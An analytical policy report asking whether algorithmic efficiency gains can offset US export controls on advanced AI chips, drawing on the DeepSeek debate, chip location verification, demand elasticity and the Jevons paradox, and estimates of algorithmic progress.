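# Whether algorithmic efficiency can substitute for ungoverned AI compute

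## Restricted AI chips and the argument from DeepSeek

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The policy assumes that developers without these chips cannot build the strongest AI systems, or can build them only later. That assumption is in question because researchers keep finding better ways to design and train models, which raises algorithmic efficiency, the model performance that a given amount of computing yields. If developers can get the same results with fewer or weaker chips, the restrictions will hold them back less than intended.

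The question drew public attention in the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two language models that performed about as well as well-known American ones and reported a surprisingly low training cost. On 27 January 2025 the NASDAQ fell more than 3 percent. Some commentators concluded that chip controls do not work, and others that Washington should tighten them.

### What AI chips do

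Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce an output, a computer converts the input into numbers and combines them with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it, and the parameters have to be read from memory fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands and has very fast memory beside it. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The A100 and H100 are older models, and Blackwell and Vera Rubin are the newest generations. Researchers call the work these chips do *compute* and measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or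 multiplication.

A developer needs compute for three purposes. One is the final training run, which produces the model. The developer feeds the network a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts every parameter to improve the predictions, repeating this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Published training costs often cover only this run. The online policy journal Just Security pointed out in *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* that DeepSeek's much-quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model left out preliminary experiments, staff and hardware purchases.

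Before that run, researchers try new network designs or different mixes of data, usually on small models, and keep what works. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND paper by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, compares the process to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures before it settles on a formula, and the failures use up materials too.

Serving users, called deployment or inference, takes compute for as long as the model stays in use, because the chips must run the network again for every word of every answer. Inference compute became more important with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and tend to answer better the longer the chain. Serving can also help development, since a company can use a running model to generate synthetic data and refine the model's reasoning through repeated use,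 as Lin and Heim note.

An efficiency gain may not help all three uses equally. A method that halves the compute needed for the final run does not directly help a lab that lacks the chips to test its next idea.

### The export controls of 2022 to 2024

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022, which kept the A100 and H100 out of China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a chip designed to comply with the rules. RAND judged that the H800 matched the H100's performance, and says the department saw its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. Before that correction, Washington extended the curbs on the A100 and H100 to some countries in the Middle East, The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing a company filing.

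The October 2023 rules required a licence for any Nvidia chip above certain performance thresholds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, among the affected chips. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has 6.7 times less computational performance than the H100, according to RAND. Lin and Heim argue that DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s if the Commerce Department had acted sooner.

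In December 2024 the export controls expanded to cover high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged right beside the processor. This memory largely determines how fast a chip can serve users, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for each new word of an answer. Reports of the plan had circulated since July, which gave Chinese firms about five months to stockpile. The H20, which also has high memory bandwidth, was still legal to export when Lin and Heim wrote in February 2025.

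These delays make it harder to draw conclusions from what Chinese labs have achieved. A developer that bought chips before a rule took effect is not short of them at first, so its success in the following year is weak evidence of how it would do without them.

President Trump has since agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, to "approved customers" in China. The agreement does not cover Blackwell or Rubin, Newsday reported. But Beijing has effectively blocked H200 imports to push local companies towards domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times.

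*Governed compute* means chips whose sale or use is restricted by a law, a contract or a built-in mechanism. *Ungoverned compute* means chips that an actor can use free of those restrictions because they were smuggled, unlocked or made by a manufacturer outside the regime. A developer is *compute-constrained* if the controls limit its compute, and *compute-rich* if it can lawfully get about as much as it can afford.

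### Controls inside the chip

Export law applies to transactions, so once a server has shipped, officials depend on paperwork and site visits to know where it went. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature of a chip, or of its firmware and cryptographic keys, that lets someone check where or how the chip operates, or limit what it does.

Chip location tracking is the nearest thing to one in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and that, by the company's count, it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the time of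 the announcement. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not list the chip models it covers, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

One of the tool's two functions is to check a chip's identity, a procedure called attestation. The chip's owner installs a small program on its servers. The program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia compares the signed measurements with reference values it recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

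Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carried a Reuters report, describes software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A slow reply proves much less, since networks can be slow for many reasons. Voltgrid News, relying on another trade outlet, reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai but not two data centres in the same city.

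The system has larger gaps than its resolution. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the H100 and its relatives cannot supply signed proof. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it over the internet. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the tool cannot by itself identify smuggled chips. Smugglers have no reason to install it. An auditor can, however, notice when a company has bought more chips than appear in the system.

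Whether Fleet Intelligence counts as a hardware-enabled mechanism depends partly on the definition. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as optional, read-only software and denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software does, however, rely on the chip's security features. A remote kill switch would fully qualify, and some American policymakers have suggested one for exported chips. Nvidia objected in August 2025 that such a switch would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips.

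### What a constrained developer can do

A compute-constrained developer has five options, which it can combine. It can buy smuggled chips. *‘I need to be more careful’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips into China. It can also rent chips in a third country and use them remotely, though the Commerce Department moved to narrow this route in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling a further fifth, Hindustan Times reported in late 2026. A third option is to buy domestic chips, chiefly from Huawei, which took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, but the foundry that makes them has limited capacity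 and cannot yet produce the most advanced designs. The developer can also get hold of a governed chip and defeat its built-in protections. How difficult this is depends on how well the maker has hardened the chip. Finally, it can do more with the chips it has.

Smuggling, renting through a gap in the rules and breaking a chip's protections are all forms of *evasion*. Buying from Huawei is not evasion, but it does add ungoverned compute. Efficiency is the only option that adds no compute, so it raises a different problem for governments. They can watch for servers at a port, but they have no comparable way to stop an engineer from finding a better training method.

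### The argument in four premises

The argument that efficiency defeats the controls is usually compressed into a sentence or two about DeepSeek. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Scarcity makes developers more efficient.
2. Developers can find the efficiency gains without the compute they are missing.
3. The gains deliver what the missing compute would have delivered.
4. Compute-rich developers do not gain as much from the same improvements.

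If all four hold, export controls and hardened chips achieve little, because a constrained developer gets about the same results as it would have with the restricted chips and has little reason to risk evasion.

An early version of the argument appeared two days after the stock market fell, in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. It summarizes the first premise as "Scarcity fosters innovation", reasoning that easy access to computing lowers the pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by filling more buildings with chips. It bases the second and third premises on DeepSeek's results, saying that the company found efficient training methods under the controls and that its models perform extraordinarily well. It makes this part of its case conditional on DeepSeek's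 claims about training costs proving accurate.

The commentary gives weaker support for the fourth premise, which is about who benefits from a method. Its evidence is that Chinese engineers are innovating in ways that their American counterparts are not, but that concerns who discovers a method. DeepSeek described its methods in a public technical paper, so the argument holds only if companies with far more chips cannot use those methods or get less out of them.

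The Brookings conclusion, that controls may actually be accelerating China's progress, is stronger than the one above. It would require efficiency gains worth more than the missing compute. "Achieve little" is easier to defend because it requires only that the gains roughly make up the difference. The Brookings conclusion is also narrower, since the commentary does not discuss hardened chips. Extending the argument to them is fair, because a mechanism that keeps chips from a developer can matter only as much as the chips matter to that developer.

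Critics answered within days. Lin and Heim, writing for RAND, deny that scarcity deserves the credit, because leading American companies also work constantly to get more from fixed compute budgets. They add that if having less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. This second point does not refute the first premise as stated, because scarcity could make a start-up more efficient per chip and still leave it far behind overall. But it counts against the four premises taken together, which imply that a shortage of chips does little to hold a developer back.

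They answer the second premise more directly, arguing that scarcity may motivate efficiency research but also limits the experiments researchers use to find improvements and the scale at which they can apply them. Nobody can settle from first principles whether the added motivation outweighs those limits.

The critics say nearly the opposite of Brookings on the fourth premise. Just Security argues that DeepSeek's advances make compute "more important, not less". A method that lets a small cluster match last year's best model should produce a better model on a much larger cluster. Lin and Heim make the same case and add that American companies may already have found similar methods and kept them private. Neither commentary measures how much a company with abundant compute gains from a given improvement, and that gain could vary between improvements.

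Both sides give the third premise the least direct discussion, although the whole argument depends on it. The following sections test all four premises, starting with what an efficiency gain would have to achieve to replace the missing chips.

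## What would make efficiency a substitute for compute

Economists use the word *substitute* more strictly than people debating DeepSeek do. Two goods are substitutes when having more of one makes a person want less of the other, as with margarine and butter. They are complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, as with printers and ink. If better algorithms are a substitute for chips, a developer that has them will have little need for the chips it cannot buy, but if they are a complement, the developer will want those chips more.

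Many goods fall between these extremes, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures where. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a buyer uses two goods, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. Suppose machine dishwashing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, and a restaurant raises its ratio of machine to hand washing by 20 percent. The elasticity is 2, and the restaurant spends about 8 percent more on machines relative to labour (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If the ratio had risen by only 5 percent, the elasticity would be 0.5 and relative spending on machines would have fallen. Economists call two goods gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

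### Efficiency as a multiplier

Algorithmic efficiency does nothing by itself. It multiplies the work that chips do, much as a car's fuel economy multiplies the petrol in its tank. If A is efficiency relative to some starting point and C is physical compute, *effective compute* is

x = A × C.

A developer with algorithmic efficiency A = 1 and physical compute C = 100 has 100 units of effective compute. If its researchers double A, the developer can get the same result with 50 units of physical compute, so the better algorithm has replaced half the chips for that result. But the developer can also run the new algorithm on all 100 units and have 200 units of effective compute.

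Under the formula, offsetting a 1 percent cut in C always takes a rise in A of about 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution between efficiency and compute is exactly one, the boundary between substitutes and complements, so the formula alone does not determine which they are. Much depends on what the developer wants the effective compute for.

The formula also treats A as the same on small and large clusters. But some methods help more in large training runs, so a developer with few chips gains less from them.

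### Four tests

For an efficiency gain to replace compute that a developer could otherwise get only by evasion, it has to pass four tests:

1. It yields the same result as the missing compute.
2. It costs less than evasion.
3. The developer can still get it when the controls deny it compute.
4. Having it makes extra compute less worth having.

Researchers express an efficiency improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. If controls leave a developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have, it needs a compute-equivalent gain of four to achieve the same result. It needs that gain in every use where it is short of chips, not only in the final training run.

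Suppose a developer wants to go from 100 to 200 units of effective compute. It can double A, which takes researchers' time and some compute for experiments, or it can get another 100 units of physical compute by smuggling or unlocking chips. Evasion risks seizure and prosecution, and often means going without technical support. Research has the advantage that the work of discovering a method is the same whether it later runs on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and a developer can skip that work if another company has already published the method. But even if research is cheap, a developer may still evade controls, because better algorithms need chips to run and may not reduce its demand for them.

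Whether efficiency can substitute for compute depends partly on how much compute it takes to find the efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that fast software progress may be hard without growth in training compute, because some innovations work only at scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues instead that researchers' effort can substitute for compute more easily in AI than comparable estimates from other fields suggest.

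### When better algorithms make chips less valuable

Even a large, cheap efficiency gain that is available to everyone could leave a constrained developer wanting chips as much as before. Whether it does depends on how the value of effective compute grows with its quantity. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only basic calculus.

Let V(x) be what x units of effective compute are worth to a developer, in money or in any other measure of what it wants. V′ is the worth of one more unit of effective compute. V″ is the rate at which that worth changes as x grows, and it is negative when each further unit adds less than the last. Since one more unit of physical compute adds A units of effective compute, it is worth

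A · V′(AC).

A rise in A pushes this number in two directions. Each chip now does more work, which makes it more valuable. But the developer already has more effective compute from the chips it owns, so each further unit of that work may be worth less. Differentiating with respect to A gives the net effect:

V′(x) + xV″(x) = V′(x)(1 − R), where R = −xV″(x)/V′(x).

R is the percentage by which the value of an additional unit of effective compute falls when x grows by 1 percent. Better algorithms make an extra chip more valuable if R is below one and less valuable if R is above one. Efficiency passes the last of the four tests only when R is above one.

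The table shows the effect on a developer with C = 100 when A rises from 1 to 3, which raises effective compute from 100 to 300. Units differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| What effective compute is worth, V(x) | R | Worth of one more unit of C at A = 1 | At A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| log x | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 − 100/x, which levels off towards 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
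| x up to a target of 200, nothing beyond it | 0 below the target | 1 | 0 |

With V = √x, the marginal value of a chip is A/(2√(AC)). It rises from 1/20 to √3/20 when better algorithms triple the developer's effective compute, so the developer would pay over 70 percent more for the next chip. With V = log x, the marginal value is A/(AC) = 1/C, which stays at 0.01 however good the algorithms get. In the case where value levels off, the next chip loses two-thirds of its value.

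A fixed target is the extreme case. At A = 1, the developer has 100 of the 200 units of effective compute it needs, and each extra unit of physical compute adds 1. At A = 1.5, it has 150 and is still short, but each extra physical unit now adds 1.5. At A = 3, it has 300, so another chip is worth nothing. Efficiency gains therefore make extra chips more attractive until the target is met.

The row that fits depends on the developer's purpose. A company that wants to run a translation service at a fixed quality resembles the last row, while a laboratory that wants the strongest model it can build has no quality level at which it would stop. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine R, because even when a score grows with the logarithm of compute, each additional point need not be worth the same. If a model that scores ten points higher can take on far more valuable work, V can grow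 much faster than the score.

Purchases give some evidence about R, though. A developer that can buy chips at a price p keeps buying until another unit of effective compute is worth its price, p/A, so V′(x) = p/A. Every improvement in A lowers that price. If R is constant, a 1 percent fall in the price leads the developer to use about 1/R percent more effective compute, so 1/R is the price elasticity of demand. When 1/R exceeds one, developers respond to better algorithms by buying more chips.

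### The Jevons paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865. He observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total coal consumption, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the *rebound effect*, and they call it a Jevons paradox when the rebound exceeds the saving.

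Suppose an engine burns 100 tonnes of coal and a new design needs half as much for the same work. If the owner's demand for work rises by 50 percent, coal use falls to 75 tonnes, so the rebound cancels half the expected saving. If demand rises by 150 percent, coal use rises to 125 tonnes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound, improved efficiency and elastic demand. Overall consumption rises only if the elasticity is above one, which is the same condition as R below one.

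Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox after DeepSeek's releases to explain why cheaper AI would not hurt demand for computing, but the analogy proves little by itself. Epoch AI objects that economists widely dispute the paradox even for modern energy markets, where most studies find that efficiency lowers total use. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved fuel, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Because the effect varies by market, predicting it for AI requires measuring demand for AI.

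The measurements so far disagree, and none fits the question well. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run price elasticities of language model usage "just above one" and concludes that there is limited scope for Jevons effects. Those elasticities put R just below one, close to the logarithmic row, where better algorithms barely change the value of a chip. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency systems that would do useful calculation, found no elasticity estimate for matrix multiplication, the core operation of AI. It cites a recent cloud computing study that estimates an elasticity of about 0.5, equivalent to an R of 2, but that study covers rented virtual machines in general.

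*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher figure, 1.42, and presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox. The figure comes from a simulation in which the price of AI services halves, so it reflects the model's assumptions and is weak evidence about real customers.

Short-run estimates probably understate the response, since companies take time to build products around a cheaper service. They also measure only the response of customers who pay for answers. A laboratory deciding how large a training run to attempt may respond quite differently, and no published elasticity covers that decision. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* claims that demand for reasoning models has no natural saturation point as long as more compute gives better performance. That is a reasonable conjecture about laboratories, but customers can stop paying extra for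 better performance long before performance stops improving.

### Epoch AI's argument about spending

Epoch AI made a fuller case in a 2025 newsletter essay responding to the claim that DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for chips. The essay treats algorithmic progress as a fall in the price of AI. If AI is a gross substitute for other things the economy buys, above all human labour, cheaper AI will draw spending away from those things and raise the share of the economy that goes to AI compute. This elasticity between AI and *other goods* is easy to confuse with the one between algorithms and chips. The better AI substitutes for human workers, the more chips and better algorithms will behave like complements.

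The essay gives two reasons why spending on compute would rise. One is the *performance effect*, in which a better algorithm lets a developer reach higher performance with the same compute, making large training runs more rewarding. The other is that cheaper and better AI services can replace other inputs in more kinds of work, so customers buy more AI services. Better algorithms also have an *access effect*, which lets developers reach a given performance with less compute, but that effect alone gives the largest laboratories little reason to expand.

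Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model, including a more compact way for the network to keep track of earlier text, to improve performance at the very largest scales too. By contrast, it argues that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly widens access. Epoch AI's argument would have much less support if the industry's progress came chiefly from distillation.

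The essay's evidence is that compute spending on AI rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) likewise concludes that better hardware and algorithms "appear to have fueled increases in compute demand". But the fact that both trends rose together doesn't show that one caused the other, and investors' enthusiasm could have driven the spending even without better algorithms.

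Epoch AI also describes how its prediction could fail. In the United States, computers grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The price of computation kept falling after that, but the share shrank, because people who already had a computer or a phone gained little from a second. AI could follow the same path. Once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute per answer would mostly reduce total compute use. In the derivation, R would have risen above one.

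The essay predicts that AI will avoid this because AI that could do most human work would have a far larger market. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so hardware's share has room to grow about a hundredfold. The disagreement therefore depends on how much valuable work more capable systems will be able to do, which efficiency data don't measure.

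### Spending since DeepSeek

In the nearly two years since DeepSeek's releases, spending has risen, as Epoch AI predicted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110 percent in a year.

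Some of this money goes to things other than chips. Google put about 35 percent of its technical investment in the quarter into data centres, and Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business. But the increase is far too large to come only from buildings and warehouses.

Meta plans to increase both its efficiency and its spending. Fitzgerald reports that the company expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion, to $135 billion. Its executives described the efficiency gain as the way to make Muse profitable, not as a reason to buy fewer chips.

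These figures measure what companies expect compute to be worth, and those expectations could be wrong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day after reporting its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. If investors lose patience, spending will drop regardless of changes in algorithmic efficiency.

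Rental prices come closer to measuring what one more chip is worth now. One-year rentals of Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to surging use of Anthropic's Claude models, new capital at AI companies, and the popularity of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. Both come from Chinese developers, and anyone can download them. Their popularity raised demand for chips, as one would expect if people find new uses for capable models when they can get them cheaply.

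Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* covers a longer period and shows more mixed results. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and only from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's generation, while it fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest chips. Part of the increase for the newest chips may come from more expensive models joining the listings. Better algorithms have not stopped the oldest chips from losing value, but they have not made the H100 cheap either, four years after its launch.

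Compute prices and purchases both rose, at least for recent chips. Both should have fallen if efficiency had reduced the demand for compute. But the way AI is used also changed in those two years. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and software agents now run for hours on a single task. The record is consistent with an R below one, but it cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of new uses for them.

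This evidence comes mostly from buyers who can buy more chips. A compute-constrained developer cannot respond to better algorithms by ordering more, so the Jevons effect would appear as a willingness to pay higher black-market prices. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, which relays a Financial Times report carried by Reuters, Chinese black-market prices for export-restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026. Stricter enforcement would also raise prices by cutting supply, and so would the general shortage that had pushed up rental prices elsewhere. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese buyers had found a substitute and no longer wanted the chips.

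## How much algorithms have improved, and at what scale

Constrained buyers may still want more chips because algorithms have improved less than the headlines suggest, or in ways that do little for a buyer with few chips. The published estimates don't show which is true. Their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, according to Epoch AI. The range is wide partly because researchers use one name for several quantities. Some of the largest gains also grow with the amount of compute a developer uses.

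### What a compute-equivalent gain measures

Researchers calculate a compute-equivalent gain by dividing an older model's training compute by that of a newer model that performs equally well. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors first tested it on translation in 2017. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23-fold.

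A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of older models that had used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, a gain of about 52 times. Combining several models takes a lot of compute for the improvement in score, so this second comparison favors the Transformer. Still, the gain differs between the two comparisons even though the method is the same.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function f of compute, so the gain can vary with scale. This means that a model trained with the old algorithm on compute C performs as well as one trained with the new algorithm on C/f(C). If f is 3 at every scale, measuring it at one scale is enough. If f rises with C, the improvement is a *scale-dependent gain*, and a figure such as "50×" means little without the amount of compute at which it holds.

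Most published rates of algorithmic improvement come from records of existing models. Researchers can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. They can also take a large set of models and fit an equation that relates performance to compute and release date. Both methods require figures for how much compute each model took, which companies often keep secret. They also require a measure of performance that stays useful for years, and few benchmarks do.

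Trend lines fitted to few data points can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that a line through those two models implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

Controlled experiments avoid these problems because the researchers train both versions themselves on the same data. But they are expensive, so academics can usually afford them only for very small models.

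### The early estimates and what revised them

Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early estimate in 2020. They found that the compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet, an image classifier that won a famous competition in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving roughly every fifteen months.

The result depends heavily on using AlexNet's accuracy as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) repeated the exercise for several levels of accuracy in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The halving time was 7.7 months for models that classify 60 percent of images correctly and 5.4 months at 84 percent. At 88 percent, close to the accuracy of the best models at the time, it was 0.7 months.

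The standard figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient over that period, which means efficiency doubled roughly every eight months, or tripled every year. Their work covers only *pre-training*, the long run on a huge body of text, and not *post-training*, in which developers refine the resulting network, for example by rewarding good answers.

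Their statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If some have better algorithms and data than others, and this quality is correlated with the amount of training data they use, the estimate is biased. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement divided by the improvement from more training data, so it comes out too high if the records make extra data look less useful than it is. Whitfill compared the records with experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. His first-pass correction cuts the rate by about a factor of nine, which would lengthen an eight-month doubling time to six years.

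Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, has acknowledged that this correction would be devastating. But a separate 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two co-authors was again 3× a year, so the factor of nine is better read as a sign that the method is fragile than as a new best estimate.

Company figures for algorithmic progress can double-count added compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical company that keeps its chips 60 percent busy, buys more, and sees utilization fall to 40 percent until its engineers restore it to 60. The company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but it has only restored its earlier utilization, and its compute total already includes the new chips. The essay's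 author says they have no experience training language models, and the claim that Amodei counts this way is a guess. Even if that guess is wrong, double counting would inflate estimates of effective compute, which is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. *Frontier progress* is the yearly gain that better algorithms give to the largest and newest training runs. The AlexNet figure measures catch-up progress. Frontier progress is harder to measure because doing so requires estimating what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and laboratories seldom run that experiment.

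Catch-up progress is probably faster. A latecomer knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the leader's output. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI explains that copying does not help the leader. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, copying existing models cannot produce a better one with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

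Two estimates of algorithmic progress appeared in December 2025. For one of them, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first needed a measure of capability that could compare old and new models, even those never tested on the same benchmark. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and predicts a score of 50 percent when the two are equal.

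The next step is to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays about the same, and to attribute the rest of the improvement to better software. The main estimate is that software improves 6× a year. The interval runs from 2× to 50× because the estimate of compute's effect rests on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama family.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress alone. For each of a series of scores on a composite index of ten benchmarks, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows compute falling 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

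Critics raised several objections:

- Some of the models that set the starting points, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods, so later models looked better than they were. The researcher dropped Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and ran the analysis again. The average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result.
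- Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make recent models look more capable than they are. The researcher accepted this as a real limitation.
- Recent models are more likely to be reasoning models, whose low training compute understates their full cost. The researcher replied that reasoning is an algorithmic advance like any other, and that the cost of answering is small beside what a dangerous user could afford. The critic did not accept this for ordinary commercial tasks, where the cost of each answer still matters.
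- Many small models learn from synthetic data written by larger ones, whose own training compute nobody counts. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main analysis for that reason. The MIRI researcher kept them in, because latecomers will normally have stronger models to learn from, and companies seldom disclose whether they have used them.

On synthetic data, the researcher is right about what catch-up progress means, but the reply shows how much the high rate depends on other people's models. A constrained developer can rely on that rate only if someone else has already used the compute and the developer has access to the result.

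The critic and the researcher ended up with similar predictions of how much the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall in the year after its release. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall and the critic about a 13-fold one.

The table shows the main estimates that Epoch AI collected in February 2026, along with Ho's best guess at the time. The intervals mix 95 percent ranges, 80 percent ranges and simple spreads of results, so they give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

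| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct reading of falling compute | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
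| MIRI researcher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho (2026), best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Gains that grow with compute

These rates are hard to reconcile with what engineers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at 10× a year the later model should use compute about a million times more efficiently. Yet the two networks look fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to explain such gains by reconstructing the 22,000× figure from individual improvements.

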